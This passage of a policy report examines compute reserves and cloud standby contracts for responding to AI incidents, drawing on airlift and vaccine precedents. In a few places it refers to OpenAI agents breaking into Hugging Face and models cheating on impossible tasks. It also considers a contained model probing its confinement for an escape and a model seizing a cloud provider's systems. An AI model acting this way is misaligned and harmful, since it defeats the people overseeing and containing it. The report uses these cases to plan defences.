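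The office would write criteria for starting and ending an activation in each kind of crisis it could foresee. When an event met the criteria for starting one, the office would begin the approval process. It could also ask for an activation in a crisis nobody had planned for, which is a sensible provision for AI incidents. A separate federal body would approve the rules for activating the reserve and allocating its computers, and an advisory board would review the reserve's readiness. The blueprint leaves the criteria to the future office, so it does not set how severe an emergency must be to qualify.

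The office would hold an exercise at least once a year to test the software and machines and to introduce computing centre staff to the people they would serve. After a real crisis, it would manage the return to normal work and record what had gone wrong.

The blueprint is less convincing on secrecy. Under it, the reserve must handle sensitive work, but users are still expected to submit a plan for releasing their data and code to the public. An investigator working with a company's model weights could not accept that condition, nor could a cyber agency with a list of unpatched flaws. The office would need a second set of rules for such cases.

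### What the blueprint would cost

The council estimated $2 million a year for the office and another $2 million a year for a software platform to connect the different owners' machines. The platform estimate looks low because the National Science and Technology Council's *FY 2021–2023 Progress Report on Pioneering the Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem* (2024) still described American research computing as "loosely federated" after several agencies had worked for three years to make it interoperable.

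Extra machines are by far the largest cost. The blueprint estimates that a participating agency needs 20 percent more capacity, which would cost 20 percent of its yearly investment in computing resources. The agency uses the extra machines for ordinary work in normal times and, in return, promises a much larger fraction of its whole system in an emergency. The blueprint does not specify that fraction.

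Suppose a centre that needs 10,000 GPUs buys 12,000. In an emergency it lends 6,000 of them for four months, or 24,000 GPU-months. Most of this capacity comes from interrupting ordinary users' work. The 2,000 extra GPUs make up for the interruption by providing 24,000 GPU-months over the year, so ordinary users get as much computing that year as they would have without the reserve, although some have to wait for it.

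The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists a request of about $1.43 billion for high-capability computing infrastructure and applications across the government in the 2026 financial year. A fifth of that, $286 million, is a rough estimate of the national bill. It is probably too high, because the category includes software and some agencies would stay out, but even a quarter of that estimate would be many times the $4 million for the office and platform.

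### The gas leak and the volcano

By 2024 the government had set up a pilot office for the reserve, and in August of that year it tried out the idea in a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion of imaginary crises. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes how 20 experts, mostly from government agencies and national laboratories, spent a day on two scenarios. The first was a large leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay, and the second was an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State, for which they discussed the situation one week and then six months after the eruption.

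The participants listed the machines, data and legal powers their agencies could contribute and what they would need from each other. They did not activate any computers, and the organisers chose to leave private companies for a later event. Neither scenario involved AI or a cyberattack, so the participants did not have to consider an intelligent adversary, information that had to stay secret, or an emergency that might disable the reserve's own machines.

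The first main finding was that the reserve had no settled scope. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, and the participants agreed that the reserve should not activate for all of them but should not wait for another Covid either. They did not decide whether it should support only research, such as predicting an eruption's effect on the global atmosphere, or also operations, such as planning evacuation routes. One participant asked in a note who would decide when to trigger the reserve and who would set the threshold. The blueprint had given that task to the program office three years earlier.

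The second was that legal authority would be harder to arrange than technology. Cohen and Patel report that an agency may need months to get permission to join the reserve or share its machines, and that this may require a new law or an order from the executive branch, even during a crisis. According to the participants' notes, NASA would need emergency authority to admit people who were not already in its systems, and the Defense Department's supercomputers were open only to its own users with security clearances. The notes also include a call for authority to move emergency work ahead of other jobs.

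This seems to conflict with the consortium's experience, since its members lent their machines within days. They could probably do so because Covid research was still research, which was already the centres' purpose. One recommendation in the notes from the exercise supports this explanation, which is to change the centres' governing documents to make clear that emergency response is part of their mission. Investigating a company's model or defending government networks would be further from a research centre's mission than studying a virus was. An agency that asks for permission only after an AI incident begins may therefore have to wait months, as Cohen and Patel describe.

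The evidence is limited because only six of the 20 participants returned the questionnaire about their agencies' resources and legal powers, and an official who sees an obstacle in a discussion may find a way round it in a real emergency. The warning is still useful, because an agency can check its authority with little effort before an emergency.

### The pilot office since 2025

According to its page on the NITRD website, the pilot office's members are the Defense Department, the Army, the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health, NSF and NITRD's coordination office. The page lists only two activities: the report on the 2024 exercise and a March 2025 workshop called DECIDE.

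The *DECIDE Workshop Report* (Arthur, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) covers a workshop where researchers, officials and companies discussed how computing could support urgent decisions. It names a program manager for the reserve, so at least one official was responsible for it at the time. But more than three years after the blueprint, it also finds "a clear need to create and establish" the reserve, and it recommends a new consortium or centre to coordinate the work. It lists cyberattacks among the crises the reserve should help with and calls for exercises about twice a year to test, among other things, whether a response is feasible in ten minutes or takes three months.

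No public sign of those exercises has appeared since. NITRD was still operating in May 2026, but neither its updated description of its work nor the programme descriptions in its annual report to Congress mention the reserve. The report also shows that the administration proposed cutting NSF's spending on this kind of research from about $1.96 billion in 2025 to $836 million in 2026. Congress may have decided otherwise, but a proposed cut of that size makes it harder to set up a new reserve that depends on buying extra machines.

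The pilot office therefore appears to be dormant, though its staff may still be working quietly and there is no clear evidence that anyone has closed it. It has never publicly activated a machine. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that CAISI+, its proposed expanded testing centre, discuss surge capacity with this pilot, but there may now be nobody at the office to talk to.

A more promising route is the National AI Research Resource, which already connects researchers with computers owned by others. It began as a pilot in January 2024, with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government Executive (2026) reported in September that NSF was making it permanent, with an operations centre to coordinate the partners and to train and support users. The consortium was able to open within days because XSEDE already had staff, software and relationships with computing centres.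 The new operations centre's stated purpose is research, but it could play the same role in an AI emergency if someone assigned it that role beforehand.

### Where a pool would help in an AI incident

A pool on the consortium's model would work best for open research into an incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, university teams could have used borrowed machines to test whether impossible tasks also push open-weight models to cheat, as METR's investigators suspected. They would not have needed OpenAI's weights or secrets, and could have published everything. Such work could help developers prevent the next attack, though it would not stop one in progress. The pool would also give outside researchers computing power independent of the company under investigation.

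Searching public code for flaws also suits a pool, since each centre could run its own copy of an open-weight model on a different set of programs. Forty centres lending five eight-GPU servers each would supply 1,600 GPUs, about the number needed, by the earlier estimate, to check 10,000 codebases in ten weeks. The centres would have to report any flaws through a secure channel, since a shared list of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to an attacker.

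Investigating a closed model requires secrecy, which the consortium's procedure would not provide. Scientists from many organisations read each proposal, and representatives of the machines' owners then chose where it would run. Those owners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with some AI developers and have invested in others. In such an investigation, their employees might learn about a rival's failure or help to decide who could examine a company their employer partly owned. A government would need a small panel of security-cleared officials with no such interests.

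**Model weights** should not be spread across a pool's centres, because every extra copy needs protecting. The pool's managers could choose one or two secure sites for the weights in advance and use the other centres only for work that does not involve them. Most of the pool's computing power would then be unavailable for work on the weights, but an investigation needs only a few hundred GPUs.

**Speed** depends on how much the members have agreed on beforehand. Once the consortium existed, its first project took two days to get from proposal to machine. That is fast enough for an investigation lasting weeks, but it is most of the time OpenAI's agents took to break into Hugging Face. To respond within hours, a pool would have to approve users, software and security arrangements before the incident, as SPRUCE did for storm forecasters. The remaining delay would be the time needed to clear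 the machines.

Chip type matters more for AI than it did for much of the Covid work. Fugaku, which has no GPUs, could run virus simulations very well. Large AI models need fast connections between chips, so centres in different cities cannot easily combine their GPUs to run a single copy. Summit's V100s had 16 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights of the trillion-parameter model used as an example earlier would have filled 63 of them, compared with six of the newer chips. An incident commander could learn very little from a total in petaflops, so a pool's register should list the model, memory and connections of the GPUs at each site, along with the software that staff have tested on them.

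A voluntary pool can't reasonably be relied on for a replacement service, which needs steady capacity for months. Members of the consortium lent their machines for projects of limited purpose, and the effort wound down as applications dwindled. Hewlett Packard Enterprise told the council that owners should not be able to opt out once their machines had been matched to a need, but few owners would accept that for half a year without payment.

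Companies may also be less willing to lend computers in an AI incident. In 2020, lending them to fight a pandemic brought good publicity and hurt nobody's business. The best chips are now scarce, so a cloud company that lends several hundred of them may have to turn away paying customers, and it will probably want a fee for keeping that capacity available.

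## How a standby contract with a cloud provider would work

Cloud companies sell several kinds of access to GPUs, some with guaranteed availability, but none of the standard products quite fits an emergency. A government doesn't know when it will need the GPUs, and a standby contract would guarantee access to them without making it pay full price while it waits.

### What cloud companies sell now

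The simplest product is on-demand capacity, where a customer starts a machine and pays until the machine is stopped. Google Cloud rates the availability of on-demand machines as "best-effort", meaning that the customer gets one if one is available. Its *Capacity overview* lists on-demand service only for general-purpose GPUs, so a customer who wants a cluster of the largest chips has to get it another way.

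Interruptible machines are much cheaper. Google discounts its version, called Spot machines, by up to 91 percent because it can take them back at any time with 30 seconds' warning, according to Google Cloud's *About accelerator consumption options for AI/ML workloads in GKE*. Google also runs a queue called Flex-start, in which customers wait for GPUs to become available and can then keep them for up to seven days.

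A reservation sets machines aside for one customer. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), a customer can hold a particular type of machine in a particular location for as long as it keeps paying. AWS charges the normal on-demand rate whether or not the customer runs anything, according to its *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*.

Scheduled capacity is a reservation with fixed dates. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* lets customers book GPU servers up to eight weeks ahead, and some blocks can start within 30 minutes. One organisation can hold up to 256 servers on any date, or 2,048 GPUs at eight per server. In June 2026 AWS (2026) extended the product to its US government regions, for periods of up to six months. The 2,048 GPUs would be just enough to run the dense replacement service worked out earlier for the 180 days that the Pentagon allowed. Google's equivalent allows 80 machines for 90 days,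 or 640 GPUs, which would cover a large investigation.

| Product | What the customer pays | Whether the machines will be there |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand | Normal rate while in use | Only if some are free |
| Interruptible | Large discount | Only until the provider wants them back |
| Queued | Often a discount | At some point, for up to a week |
| Reserved | Normal rate, used or idle | Yes, once the provider accepts the request |
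| Scheduled | The whole booked period | Yes, on the booked dates |

According to Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation*, a reservation request fails if the location has no free capacity. A government that waits for an incident before reserving machines therefore runs the same risk of finding none available as one that rents on demand.

The products also have gaps in their coverage of the machines AI work needs most. Microsoft does not offer these reservations for its ND series, which it designs for large AI models. AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* lists the machine families that customers can reserve for a future date, but omits the P family, which contains AWS's largest Nvidia GPUs. The name "Reserved Instances" can also mislead buyers. At Microsoft, these provide a discount for a one- or three-year commitment but do not guarantee capacity,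 and the regional version at AWS works the same way.

A government could already build a small reserve out of these products. Since November 2025, AWS customers have been able to lend idle reserved machines to other parts of their own organisation and reclaim them for critical work (AWS, *Amazon EC2 announces interruptible Capacity Reservations*, 2025). A cyber agency could reserve GPUs, let a research agency use them on ordinary days and preempt that agency's work in an emergency. This is a good arrangement if the government has enough interruptible work to fill the machines, but the government pays the full rate all year.

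A private deal between Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave comes closer to a standby contract. Under an order worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia has agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers until 2032. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports that Nvidia said the agreement guarantees computing capacity will be in place when needed. A similar agreement with a government could give a provider the confidence to build more. But a right to unsold machines is least useful when demand is high, which is when a government is most likely to want them, so the government would need a right to machines that the provider has already sold to somebody else.

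### Quantity, delivery and trigger

Suppose a government wants 512 GPUs for investigations and the option of 1,900 for a replacement service. The contract should specify the chip model, the memory on each chip, the connections between servers and how many GPUs must sit in a single cluster, because a number of GPUs alone would be too vague. Microsoft warns customers that machine type is usually the tightest limit on capacity, especially for machines with GPUs.

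The provider will want some freedom to substitute equipment during a contract that lasts several years. A contract that CoreWeave filed with American regulators allows like-for-like substitutions only if they don't delay the service or harm its performance, security or availability. A government should add a right to newer chips, perhaps every year.

The contract should also let the government add capacity, because a replacement service sized for a quiet month could be too small in its first week. DefenseScoop quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that network use rose fourfold during the war with Iran.

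**Delivery** could come in stages, for example 64 GPUs within four hours, 512 within a day and 1,900 within three days. Each stage should count as delivered only when government staff can log in and run an agreed test program, because a server that appears on a bill may still lack working network connections. The government also has to get its quota, the maximum number of machines its account may start, raised in advance, because Microsoft checks the quota separately from whether machines are available.

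**The trigger** should be a written notice from a named official, or from a deputy on nights and holidays. The provider should not be able to dispute whether the emergency is real, because the dispute might outlast the incident. To protect the provider from a customer that declares an emergency whenever it runs short of GPUs, the contract could limit the number of activations each year and charge more for extra ones. The trigger also has to cover AI hazards that have not yet harmed anyone.

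### The retainer and the displaced customers

A standby contract needs a price for using the machines as well as a retainer. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal for a similar arrangement in weapons production, in which private investors would fund the weapons and the Pentagon would hold options to buy them at preset prices. Unlike investors holding stored weapons, a cloud provider will want to keep renting out its GPUs until the government invokes the contract.

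The provider can rent the standby machines to customers who accept interruption in exchange for a lower price. If those customers pay 40 percent below the normal rate, the government's retainer has to cover roughly that difference, plus the cost of staff and tests. If the provider would have sold the machines as interruptible anyway, the retainer could be much smaller.

The government and the provider should agree in advance on a formula for the usage price. Without one, the government would pay the market price in an emergency, and prices change even in ordinary times. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that AWS raised the price of its scheduled GPU blocks by about 15 percent.

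The provider also has to be able to clear the machines without breaking its promises to other customers. CoreWeave's contract with Meta, for example, gives Meta exclusive use of the machines it reserves. CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from multi-year contracts under which customers pay whether or not they use the capacity, so it may have few machines it is free to take back. The standby contract should therefore identify the pool the GPUs will come from, such as servers rented to interruptible customers, used for the provider's own research, or kept spare, and require the provider to keep that pool larger than the capacity it has promised.

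If a safety recall forces a developer to withdraw a popular model, the GPUs that were running it sit idle until the developer finds a substitute. These machines have suitable memory and connections, and the government could use them without displacing anyone. A contract could give the government priority access to any capacity that a recall frees, although the developer might need some of it to investigate its own model.

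### Approval, staff and rehearsals

Security approval has to come before the emergency. The contract should list the buildings the provider may use, the most sensitive data each can hold and the staff cleared to enter. It should also settle what happens when government work looks like abuse of the service. ConductAtlas' *AWS Acceptable Use Policy* quotes a clause that lets Amazon suspend a customer immediately and without notice for breaking its rules. Terms that AWS (2012) wrote for US federal agencies also allowed immediate suspension, though with written notice to the agency's contracting officer.

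Investigators who rerun a model's attack on a copy of a website, or a cyber agency that scans thousands of systems, could easily trigger the provider's automatic defences. An account suspension would then seriously disrupt their work. The contract should approve these activities in advance and require the provider to phone a named official before any suspension, unless the model is escaping containment.

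Access to GPUs also doesn't include access to a model. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, described to Fortune (2026) a fear that the software might go down or refuse a request in the middle of the next war. A contract for GPUs would help with an outage only if the government had another copy of the model, and it wouldn't help with a refusal. The government needs either to store its fallback model with the provider, under a licence that covers emergency use, or to sign a separate contract in which a developer promises a stated number of tokens a day.

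The provider should supply engineers who know the cluster and are on call at all hours. The government also needs its own staff who have used that provider's tools, because engineers trained on one cloud will be slow on another.

**Tests** should be real activations. Without warning, an official could call for the first 64 GPUs twice a year, running the fallback model on them, and for all 512 once a year. The government would pay for the machines it used. Some tests should start with part of the infrastructure out of service. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) recommends that military exercises include damaged data centres and power grids. A civilian agency could likewise rehearse with the provider's nearest region switched off.

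### Penalties, deletion and exit

Ordinary cloud penalties are far too small for this purpose. In Microsoft's worked example, a customer receives a 10 percent credit for a reserved machine that is unavailable for 55 minutes and nothing for another that is unavailable for 15 minutes. For an eight-GPU server at $4 per GPU-hour, a 10 percent credit on a month's bill is about $2,300.

When GPUs are scarce, a provider could make much more than that by breaking its promise. If another customer offers $8 per GPU-hour and the government's price is $4, refusing a 20-day call for 512 GPUs earns the provider almost $1 million extra. The penalty has to exceed that gain, and the provider should also have to find substitute machines from a competitor and pay any difference in price. Even a large penalty comes too late to help with the incident, so the tests matter more.

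Lawyers should closely review the force majeure clause, a standard clause that excuses a company from its duties after events beyond its control. If it covers cyberattacks and surges in demand, it may excuse the provider in the emergencies the government has been paying it to prepare for.

**Deletion** is simplest if the government encrypts everything and keeps the keys, because destroying the keys makes any leftover copies unreadable. For the most sensitive work, the government may also want to keep or destroy the drives. Investigators have to save their evidence first, but machines rented under standard terms can shut down before they finish. AWS begins shutting down the machines in a scheduled block at 11:00 UTC on the last day, so an experiment still running then would be lost. An emergency contract should let the government extend its use of the machines, and should forbid automatic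 shutdown until the government confirms that it has its data.

Exit terms should give the government time to replace the provider. Nvidia and CoreWeave can each end their agreement with 30 days' notice after a breach, according to Converge Digest. That may suit two companies that know each other well, but a government could need a year to approve a new building and connect its systems. It would be safer to require the provider to give a year's notice and to keep providing compute until any emergency already under way is over. The government should also be able to leave without penalty if an unacceptable buyer acquires the provider.

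### Priority access in the AI Action Plan

The closest thing to an American policy on standby contracts is a single recommendation in the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It tells the Defense Department to prioritise agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The stated aim is to prepare the department for "a significant conflict". The plan doesn't specify amounts, prices or deadlines, or whose work would be displaced.

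It is unclear whether the Pentagon has signed any agreement of this kind. The agreements it announced in May 2026 put companies' AI on classified networks, which doesn't give the Pentagon first claim on their machines. In August, Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* that the Pentagon planned to open its $9 billion cloud contract to companies beyond the four that already hold it. Such a contract makes buying faster because it settles many of the terms beforehand, but it doesn't by itself reserve capacity. Two proposals, from April and August 2026, urge the Pentagon to arrange emergency access to commercial data centres, which suggests that it had not yet done so, at least publicly.

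The April proposal comes from Major Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force officer on a fellowship at Georgetown University. In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan*, Carroll (2026) says a war could force the military to retrain its AI models quickly, often on thousands of GPUs. Classified data centres could stockpile chips for this, but many would sit idle between crises, and there still might not be enough. She instead proposes letting the military run classified work in ordinary commercial data centres under emergency conditions defined in advance, with software controls in place of physical separation, although current rules forbid this.

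Carroll accepts that software controls can fail, but argues that the risk may be worth taking if it means retraining a critical model in days rather than weeks. The article's main evidence that the controls work is Google Cloud, which already uses them to protect sensitive government information. But that information is unclassified, and a foreign intelligence service would probably try much harder to steal war plans. The evidence therefore better supports relying on these controls for sensitive civilian work than for the classified work Carroll has in mind.

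The August proposal, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, is more cautious about security. Its "Strategic Compute Reserve" would negotiate access to commercial data centres in advance, and secure and certify them in peacetime so they could switch to classified work in a war. Both proposals are modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. As evidence of need, the think tank cites 89 percent growth in the Pentagon's classified AI workloads in a month during the war with Iran.

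Certifying buildings early costs more, but it avoids having to decide during a crisis whether a building is safe enough. The government may have some suitable sites. In March the Army chose two companies for negotiations over commercial data centres on its land, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The Air Force is also offering land, and according to Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, those centres will mainly serve commercial customers. As the landlord, the government is well placed to ask for the right to use some of the machines in an emergency.

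### What changes for a civilian AI incident

All three proposals are about war, and several of their terms would be wrong for an AI incident. A declared national emergency is too high a threshold, since investigators may need GPUs while the facts are still in doubt. The Defense Department is also the wrong customer for most of the work. A civilian testing institute or cyber agency would need its own right to activate the contract, or a written agreement that the department will activate it on request.

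The AI Action Plan's section on AI incidents recommends that agencies update their response plans and include AI in the standards and portable equipment of response teams. The plan mentions computing capacity only in its recommendation about war.

An investigation would need fewer GPUs than the thousands that Carroll expects for retraining, and much of the cyber work would not be secret. But a civilian government would find it harder to justify displacing customers. People might accept a hospital's AI system slowing down during a war, but they would probably object if it slowed down so that an agency could study a chatbot. The pool of displaceable work should exclude essential services from the start.

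### Software walls and physical walls

In an ordinary commercial cloud, customers share buildings, staff, network equipment and the system that starts and stops machines. Software keeps them apart by giving each customer a separate virtual machine, encrypting stored data and checking who may open what. This protects well against other customers and careless employees, but a serious flaw in the shared system or a dishonest administrator with enough access can defeat it.

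A government could use confidential computing to protect a company's model weights or its own staff's queries on rented machines, with much less need to trust the provider. The processor keeps the customer's data encrypted in memory while working on it, so even the provider's administrators cannot read it. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which software it has loaded, which the customer checks before releasing the decryption keys. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs support the technique.

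This protection doesn't stop the provider from switching the machine off, or someone watching the network from seeing when the work happens and how much data moves. The customer also has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have broken this kind of protection on several processors, sometimes with cheap equipment attached to the memory. Attaching it requires getting into the building, and Carroll notes that commercial centres have less physical security than classified ones and may employ foreign nationals.

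Another problem with confidential computing is that it protects the workload from the machine's owner, when investigators need to contain a dangerous model. The model could look for a flaw in the software that confines it, and encrypted memory would make it harder for the provider to notice.

Physical separation, as in an accredited facility, removes the connection to outside networks. An outside attacker then can't use a flaw in the cloud's management software to get in, and a model can't escape over the network. Separation doesn't stop a dishonest insider or a supplier who tampered with the equipment before delivery, and it slows every software update.

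A sensible contract would offer several levels of security, from an ordinary cloud, through confidential computing, to machines that staff can physically disconnect. The most secure level could be a separate hall in a commercial data centre, with the hall used for ordinary work until the contract is activated. Staff would then cut the hall's outside connections, wipe the machines, check that earlier customers left nothing in the low-level software, and load the government's work. The Special Competitive Studies Project proposes something close to this. Preparing the hall takes longer than starting a virtual machine, and only rehearsals would show how much longer.

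### When every customer calls at once

A provider can promise the same machines to several customers, as an airline sells more tickets than it has seats. Suppose ten governments each pay for the right to use 2,000 GPUs, and the provider keeps 6,000 ready, enough for three of them. If each government has a 5 percent chance of claiming its GPUs in any month, and the claims are unrelated, more than three governments will claim them in the same month about once in a thousand months. The arrangement looks safe and keeps the retainer low.

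When an AI incident leads one government to call on its contract, others are likely to do the same. A flaw in widely used software, such as PHP, threatens every government in the same week, and the recall of a popular model leaves them all without a service. All ten governments might then call on a provider that can supply only three. The contract should therefore require the provider to disclose how many claims exist on the same machines and let an auditor check. A government that wants machines reserved for it alone will have to pay more.

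The largest cloud companies are American, which creates another risk for governments outside the United States. If those companies promised the Pentagon priority, a European government's claim might rank below the Pentagon's. Washington can also interrupt a service directly. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its most capable models, which briefly took the models offline worldwide.

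### When the provider is part of the problem

The provider may have commercial reasons to be unhelpful. Several cloud companies develop AI models, own shares in developers or depend on them for revenue. In April 2026 Anthropic signed a contract with CoreWeave worth several billion dollars, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). If investigators wanted to examine an Anthropic model on CoreWeave's machines, CoreWeave would be helping to investigate one of its large customers. It might cooperate fully, but its managers would know that an unfavourable finding could cost the company revenue.

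The contract can reduce this risk by denying the provider's sales staff and partners access to information about the investigation, and by giving the government the right to switch providers. It should also require the provider to disclose its financial ties to AI developers each year, since new deals are frequent.

An incident could also begin inside the provider. A model that has taken control of some of a cloud company's systems may be able to see or disrupt the government's response if the response depends on the same management software as those systems. Changing the contract's terms would do little to reduce this risk, so the government needs machines with another company or some of its own.

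### Outages and drone strikes

On 20 October 2025 a fault at AWS in northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government operations, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The fault began in the automated system that manages the internet addresses of an Amazon database service and spread to other services that relied on that database. For much of the day customers in the region had trouble starting new virtual machines, although most machines already running kept working.

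This failure is awkward for a standby contract because activation consists largely of starting new machines. The government might be unable to use the GPUs even if they were present, powered and reserved. One partial remedy is to keep a few servers running all the time with the fallback model loaded. Another is to hold the rest in a region that can start machines without help from the failed region, and to test that it can.

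Physical attack became a practical concern in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit three AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. DefenseScoop said this was probably the first publicly confirmed combat strike on a large American-run cloud data centre. According to Balents, Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a target list with dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

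The strikes bear on where to put a reserve, even though they were part of a war and most AI incidents will not involve drones. Several of the sites were close enough together for one campaign to reach them, so a backup in the next building, or even the next country, may not be far enough away. The strikes are also a reason to keep military and civilian work separate. Balents argues that a data centre which contributes meaningfully to military activity loses its claim to be neutral, and that sharing it with commercial customers becomes a liability. A government that runs its civilian AI response in the same data centre as its targeting software may expose the response to attack.

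### What a second provider adds

The usual remedy for dependence on one company is to sign with several. This works well against an outage, a bankruptcy or a conflict of interest at a single provider, and it strengthens the government's bargaining position when contracts come up for renewal. The extra capacity needed falls as the number of providers rises. To keep 1,900 GPUs after losing any one provider, a government needs 3,800 with two providers, 2,850 with three and about 2,540 with four.

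Those savings are limited because each cloud has its own tools, security approvals and contacts, so every new provider requires more training and testing. Large models also need GPUs in the same cluster, which sets a minimum useful size for each contract. Two or three providers are probably enough for most governments.

The companies may also be less independent than they look. Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in 2023 and 2024, so a government that signed with both might have two contracts that rely on the same building. Providers also share chip suppliers, power grids and much of their software. *Addressing Concentration Risk in Federal IT*, an April 2024 exercise, examined what happens when one product dominates a government's systems. Schwartz, Banghart and McGiff concluded that the US standards agency should work out how to measure this risk and that the White House should have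 agencies look for it. A government can start by asking each provider for its data centre's address, owner and power source, then checking whether any answers match.

In a widespread incident, even independent providers would be busy at the same time and short of the same chips. Extra contracts would ease that shortage only if the retainers were large enough, and lasted long enough, to persuade someone to build more machines.

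## How standby contracts performed in airlift, vaccines and cyber response

There is no public record of a government calling on a standby contract for GPUs in an emergency, so evidence on how such contracts perform must come from other fields. Governments have arranged for companies to keep aircraft, vaccine plants, security experts and disaster supplies ready. The results range from airliners that flew within a day to a vaccine plant that wasted hundreds of millions of doses.

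### Airliners on call since 1951

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet lets the US military call on passenger and cargo aircraft that belong to American airlines. The government created it in 1951, after the Berlin airlift, according to the Pentagon inspector general's review *The DoD's Use of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (2022). Airlines join voluntarily and in return get preference when competing for the Pentagon's peacetime passenger and cargo business. Because this business takes the place of a retainer, the cost of readiness is hard to calculate. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, the fleet had 450 aircraft in August 2021, and airlines had to keep four cockpit crews for each one.

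The military can call up aircraft in three stages. Stage I provides long-range aircraft when peacetime needs rise sharply, Stage II is for a major regional war, and Stage III is for a national emergency or a larger war. Airlines have 24, 48 or 72 hours to respond, depending on the stage, according to The War Zone's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is And Why It's Been Activated*.

The Pentagon has activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet three times. It went as far as Stage II for the Gulf War of 1990–91, and it used Stage I passenger aircraft for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The third activation was for the evacuation from Afghanistan in August 2021. Military aircraft flew people from Kabul to bases in Europe and the Middle East, and the airlines took them on to the United States.

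The Pentagon first asked airlines to volunteer, and those that did eventually carried over 29,000 evacuees. When volunteers were clearly not going to be enough, the Air Force warned 11 airlines on 20 August that it might activate them. On 22 August it called up 18 aircraft from six airlines, and all six confirmed within an hour that they could provide them. The first missions began the next day, according to Janes' *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions*. By 10 September the activated fleet had carried over 25,000 people.

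This is good evidence that a standby contract can work quickly, but the Pentagon called up only 4 percent of the fleet, partly to limit disruption to air travel. The volunteers also carried more people than the activated aircraft did. A provider's goodwill may therefore matter as much as its contract, at least in an emergency that attracts public sympathy.

DoD OIG also found that airlines that had flown for the military before adapted more easily than the others. The Air Force released Hawaiian Airlines because the airline had no operations in the European region. The worst problems came from poor information about passengers. Planners did not know how many evacuees to expect or where they needed to go, and airport staff wrote some passenger lists by hand. Flights chartered by the State Department arrived unexpectedly at bases until the military placed liaison officers in the department.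 A compute reserve could easily have the same trouble, with several agencies sending it work without telling each other, even if its GPUs were ready within the hour.

### The vaccine plant in Baltimore

Emergent BioSolutions, an American drug manufacturer, owned a plant called Bayview that the US government had been helping prepare for pandemics since 2012. In 2020 the government gave the company a $628 million contract (Eglovitch, 2021, *Legislators blast Emergent officials at House hearing*). Bayview then made the active ingredients for the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca Covid vaccines.

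Emergent's plant had the capacity and started production, but much of the vaccine it made was unusable, though regulators cleared some batches. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) counted 525 million lost doses. About 240 million of those were wasted in late 2020 and early 2021, before the public knew of any problem, according to Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known*. The company and US officials had previously disclosed only 85 million.

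Emergent's plant had hired many people who lacked experience and training in making vaccines. Federal drug regulators warned Emergent about this as early as April 2020, according to WEIS Radio's *Emergent BioSolutions discarded ingredients for 400 million COVID-19 vaccines, probe finds*, but the problems continued for months. AstraZeneca sent a team in November 2020 and concluded that poor cleaning was one cause of the repeated contamination. Maryland Matters' *Congressional Report* adds that rubbish had piled up so high that one executive asked another when somebody would remove it.

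In March 2021 Emergent's plant accidentally mixed AstraZeneca's ingredient into 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. *Emergent's Covid vaccine problems more extensive than previously known*, a news report on the House investigation, says production then stopped for three months. It reports an allegation that Emergent had hidden possibly faulty batches from regulators in February 2021. After the plant reopened, it made another 135 million doses that failed quality checks.

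### Europe's fee for idle promises

The European Union signed contracts for a similar purpose, called EU FAB, in June 2023. HaDEA (2023), the EU agency that handled the purchase, reports that four contractors agreed to keep capacity ready to make 325 million vaccine doses a year in an emergency. Their plants, in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, cover three vaccine technologies, so the EU does not have to guess which one the next pandemic will require.

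Under their contracts with the EU, Pfizer and other vaccine makers keep their plants and use them for ordinary production. The EU pays them a "preparedness fee" for priority when it needs vaccines. The European Commission (2022) planned to spend €160 million a year on this for up to eight years. That is about 49 cents a year for each dose of annual capacity, or €1.28 billion over the full term, even if the EU never orders a vaccine. The companies must also keep their facilities up to date and monitor their supply chains, stockpiling materials where necessary, according to Zawya's *EU secures vaccine deals with Pfizer and others for future pandemic*.

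Regular production should protect against some of what went wrong at Bayview, since a plant that sells medicines every week needs trained staff and working cleaning procedures. But there is no public sign that the EU has activated the contracts, so this protection appears untested. Once an emergency begins, officials must still choose a vaccine, sign a supply contract, decide to activate the plants and send a manufacturing order. The fee reserves production capacity, and the EU pays for the vaccine separately.

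### Security experts for 27 countries

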